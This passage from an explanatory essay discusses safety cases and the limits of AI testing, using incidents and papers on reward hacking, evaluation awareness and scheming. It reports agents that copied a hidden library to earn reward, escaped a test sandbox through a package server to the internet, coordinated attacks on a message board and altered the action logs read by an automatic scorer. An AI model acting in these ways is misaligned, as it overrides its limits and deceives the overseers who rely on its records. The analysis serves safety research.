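Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 exploits a gap and scores higher than any honest program. A programmer who tries five versions has about a 0.05% chance of finding such a program. For an agent that tries 20,000, the chance is

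1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

The agent will then keep the cheating program because it has the highest score. This calculation treats the candidates as independent, but a real agent learns from each error message and score, so it may need far fewer attempts.

A passing score is therefore weaker evidence after a long search than after a short one. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final evaluation with inputs the agent has never encountered. Adding reviewers helps less if they all use the same requirements and model of the environment, because they can miss the same problems.

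This doesn't require an intention to deceive. A cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects can raise its score by tipping dust onto the floor and collecting it again. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It can produce the kind of misleading argument Poddey and colleagues describe, but no longer by chance, because the search selects programs that the test misjudges.

Reinforcement learning can make such shortcuts more common, because developers reward a model for successful attempts, which makes similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. When OpenAI reviewed the training behind the incident, it found that such cheating had become more common as training went on. The research model had also trained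 while agents could use the improvised message board and reach the internet, so it may have learned to look for both.

Tasks with no legitimate solution make the problem worse, because a model can pass them only by cheating, so any reward it gets on them is for cheating.

The message board also undermined any failure rate calculated from the test, because such calculations normally treat each run as independent, and one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% soon joined in. A thousand earlier runs without a break-in would have been weak evidence of what agents would do once they could share their findings.

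### When a model recognises a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it would in use. Volkswagen engineers broke this assumption by programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. An AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.05% of runs. By the zero-failure formula, 300 clean runs would normally be enough to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but with this model the testers would need 6,000. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would be enough. The testers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know how many tests the model recognises.

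The ExploitGym agents' instructions warned that unintended approaches would fail, so the agents could tell they were in a test. They did not know exactly how the scorer worked, but they expected it to read the record of their actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in altering this record, or around 50% under looser criteria. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all of them small trials of the technique. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not human reviewers.

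These percentages don't apply to AI agents in general, because METR's dataset contained only agents linked to the message board or the attack, and many of them had impossible tasks. The AI classifier that did the counting missed at least one known case, and a skilful alteration might leave no trace. The figures describe what agents do when they know about a test, so they don't measure how often agents recognise an unannounced one.

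They still show a weakness in the evidence for a safety case, which is that agents like these may be able to rewrite the records used to assess them. The shuttle's brake log may be inaccurate, but the shuttle cannot rewrite it to pass an inspection. Developers therefore need a record that the agent cannot access, just as the drone in the apartment needed a second measurement of its distance from the wall.

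A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software from its public products. The models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some of these experiments. This suggests that customers would rarely see such behaviour. But the results are OpenAI's own and partly preliminary, and they don't show what would happen if a customer used different instructions.

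### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to advanced AI models in 2024. In March of that year, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors set out four arguments a developer could make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the second is that outside measures would prevent it from causing one, and the third is that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. In the fourth, meant for much more powerful systems, the developer would rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

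Each argument needs different evidence. To argue that a model is unable to do harm, a developer has to bring out its full ability in tests, which is why OpenAI had switched safeguards off. The argument fails if the model performs below its ability. Evaluation awareness threatens an argument from trustworthiness even more directly, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

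A developer can write a safety case for a test as well as for a product. For ExploitGym, the top claim might have been *this test will not harm anyone outside OpenAI*. The first two assumptions in the table of failed assumptions would have come directly below it, and the discovery of internet access in May would have refuted one of them. If the people who made the discovery had known about the safety case, somebody would have had to repair the argument or stop the tests.

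*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. It is weaker evidence of that now, because AI can produce a coherent argument that nobody involved understands, and companies are under pressure to decide quickly. The paper therefore proposes assessing understanding separately, using a method based on Assurance 2.0.

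The method starts from four things a decision-maker has to understand: the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. A shared document then explains why the available understanding is good enough. It covers whether the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and agrees with outside knowledge. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the decision. For example, the assumption that the shuttle brakes at a constant 2.4 m/s² would be one in dry weather, but not on wet leaves.

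The decision-maker also writes a statement claiming to understand enough to make this particular decision. It records what they do not understand and whether that matters. Tests check whether they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They examined the risk of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals, for example by hiding a fault in the code. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for this risk and asked what RobotCorp would have to add.

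One of RobotCorp's claims concerns taking the agent out of service if something goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing problems. There is a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it. The agent may become more capable while the safety case is still in use. Code the agent has already written may be inside robots that customers have bought, and switching off the agent would not remove a hidden fault from them.

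Barrett and colleagues count it as a success that working through the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. The trial was limited because the researchers played the roles themselves and nobody took the tests of understanding they had devised. The researchers also found that developers of leading AI models do not currently supply safety cases that customers could build on, so a real RobotCorp would lack much of the information it needed.

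The on-call staff's situation on 27 June would have been a good test of the idea. They knew about the scanning and the message board, so they could have explained what had happened, but predicting what the agents would do next was harder. If the staff had been required to make that prediction and record their uncertainty, they might have stopped the run, although there is no way to know.

### Deciding with partial understanding

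Nobody could have understood everything 1,200 agents were doing. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) accepts this as normal in computer security and proposes six requirements for acting responsibly despite it. An organisation should state its assumptions and the limits of its understanding, keep evidence that others can inspect, make somebody responsible, and record what remains unknown. People must be able to act on what they know, and they must keep that knowledge up to date.

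Dykstra argues that even if managers have always relied on work they didn't fully understand, people who delegate to other people can rely on institutions that AI agents lack. Managers can question a colleague who approves a change and hold them responsible. Colleagues also work at a speed that reviewers can match, and they often admit when they are unsure. An agent produces work faster than people can review it, and anyone who can influence its inputs may be able to steer it. On the message board, agents took requests and assignments from other agents.

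Dykstra also suggests measuring "invalidation latency", roughly the time an organisation takes to withdraw a conclusion after an assumption behind it fails. At OpenAI, agents first got through the package server to the internet on 26 May, and the company shut down ExploitGym on 20 July. That was 55 days after the agents first got through and 23 days after the alarm on 27 June. Either figure would be a useful warning for the next test. An organisation could measure its latency in a drill by deliberately breaking an assumption and timing the response.

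### Can anyone bound the purpose and setting?

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance what it will be used for or in what setting, because customers bring their own tasks, data and tools. One may use the model to translate a letter and another to write code for a robot. The model has no equivalent of the shuttle's loop, and its permitted uses would be far too many to analyse one by one. A safety case for the claim that *this model is safe* would therefore have to cover purposes that nobody has thought of yet.

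This objection is convincing against such a broad claim, but developers can make narrower ones. RobotCorp's case covers one company, one use and one kind of danger. A case for a test covers one environment over a few days. The developer can supply evidence about the model, and the customer can add evidence about the setting. But splitting the work this way can cause new mistakes, because the customer may rely on an assumption the developer never made.

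Constraints are another way to narrow the claim. The rule that a test agent must have no route to outside systems applies whatever the agent is trying to do. According to Krentsel and colleagues, blocking outgoing connections and access to real passwords would have contained both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents. An engineer can check such a rule before a test begins, which is much easier than predicting how a thousand agents will behave.

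The ExploitGym test had a narrow purpose and appeared to be closed off. OpenAI had set its boundary on paper, but the package server left a way out. Stating a boundary is not enough for a general-purpose agent, because the agent may search for a gap in it. Evidence that the boundary holds must therefore come from people or tools that try at least as hard as the agent to get through it. OpenAI now plans to use its own models for this, so it will also need to show that they don't overlook the same gaps as the agents they are checking.
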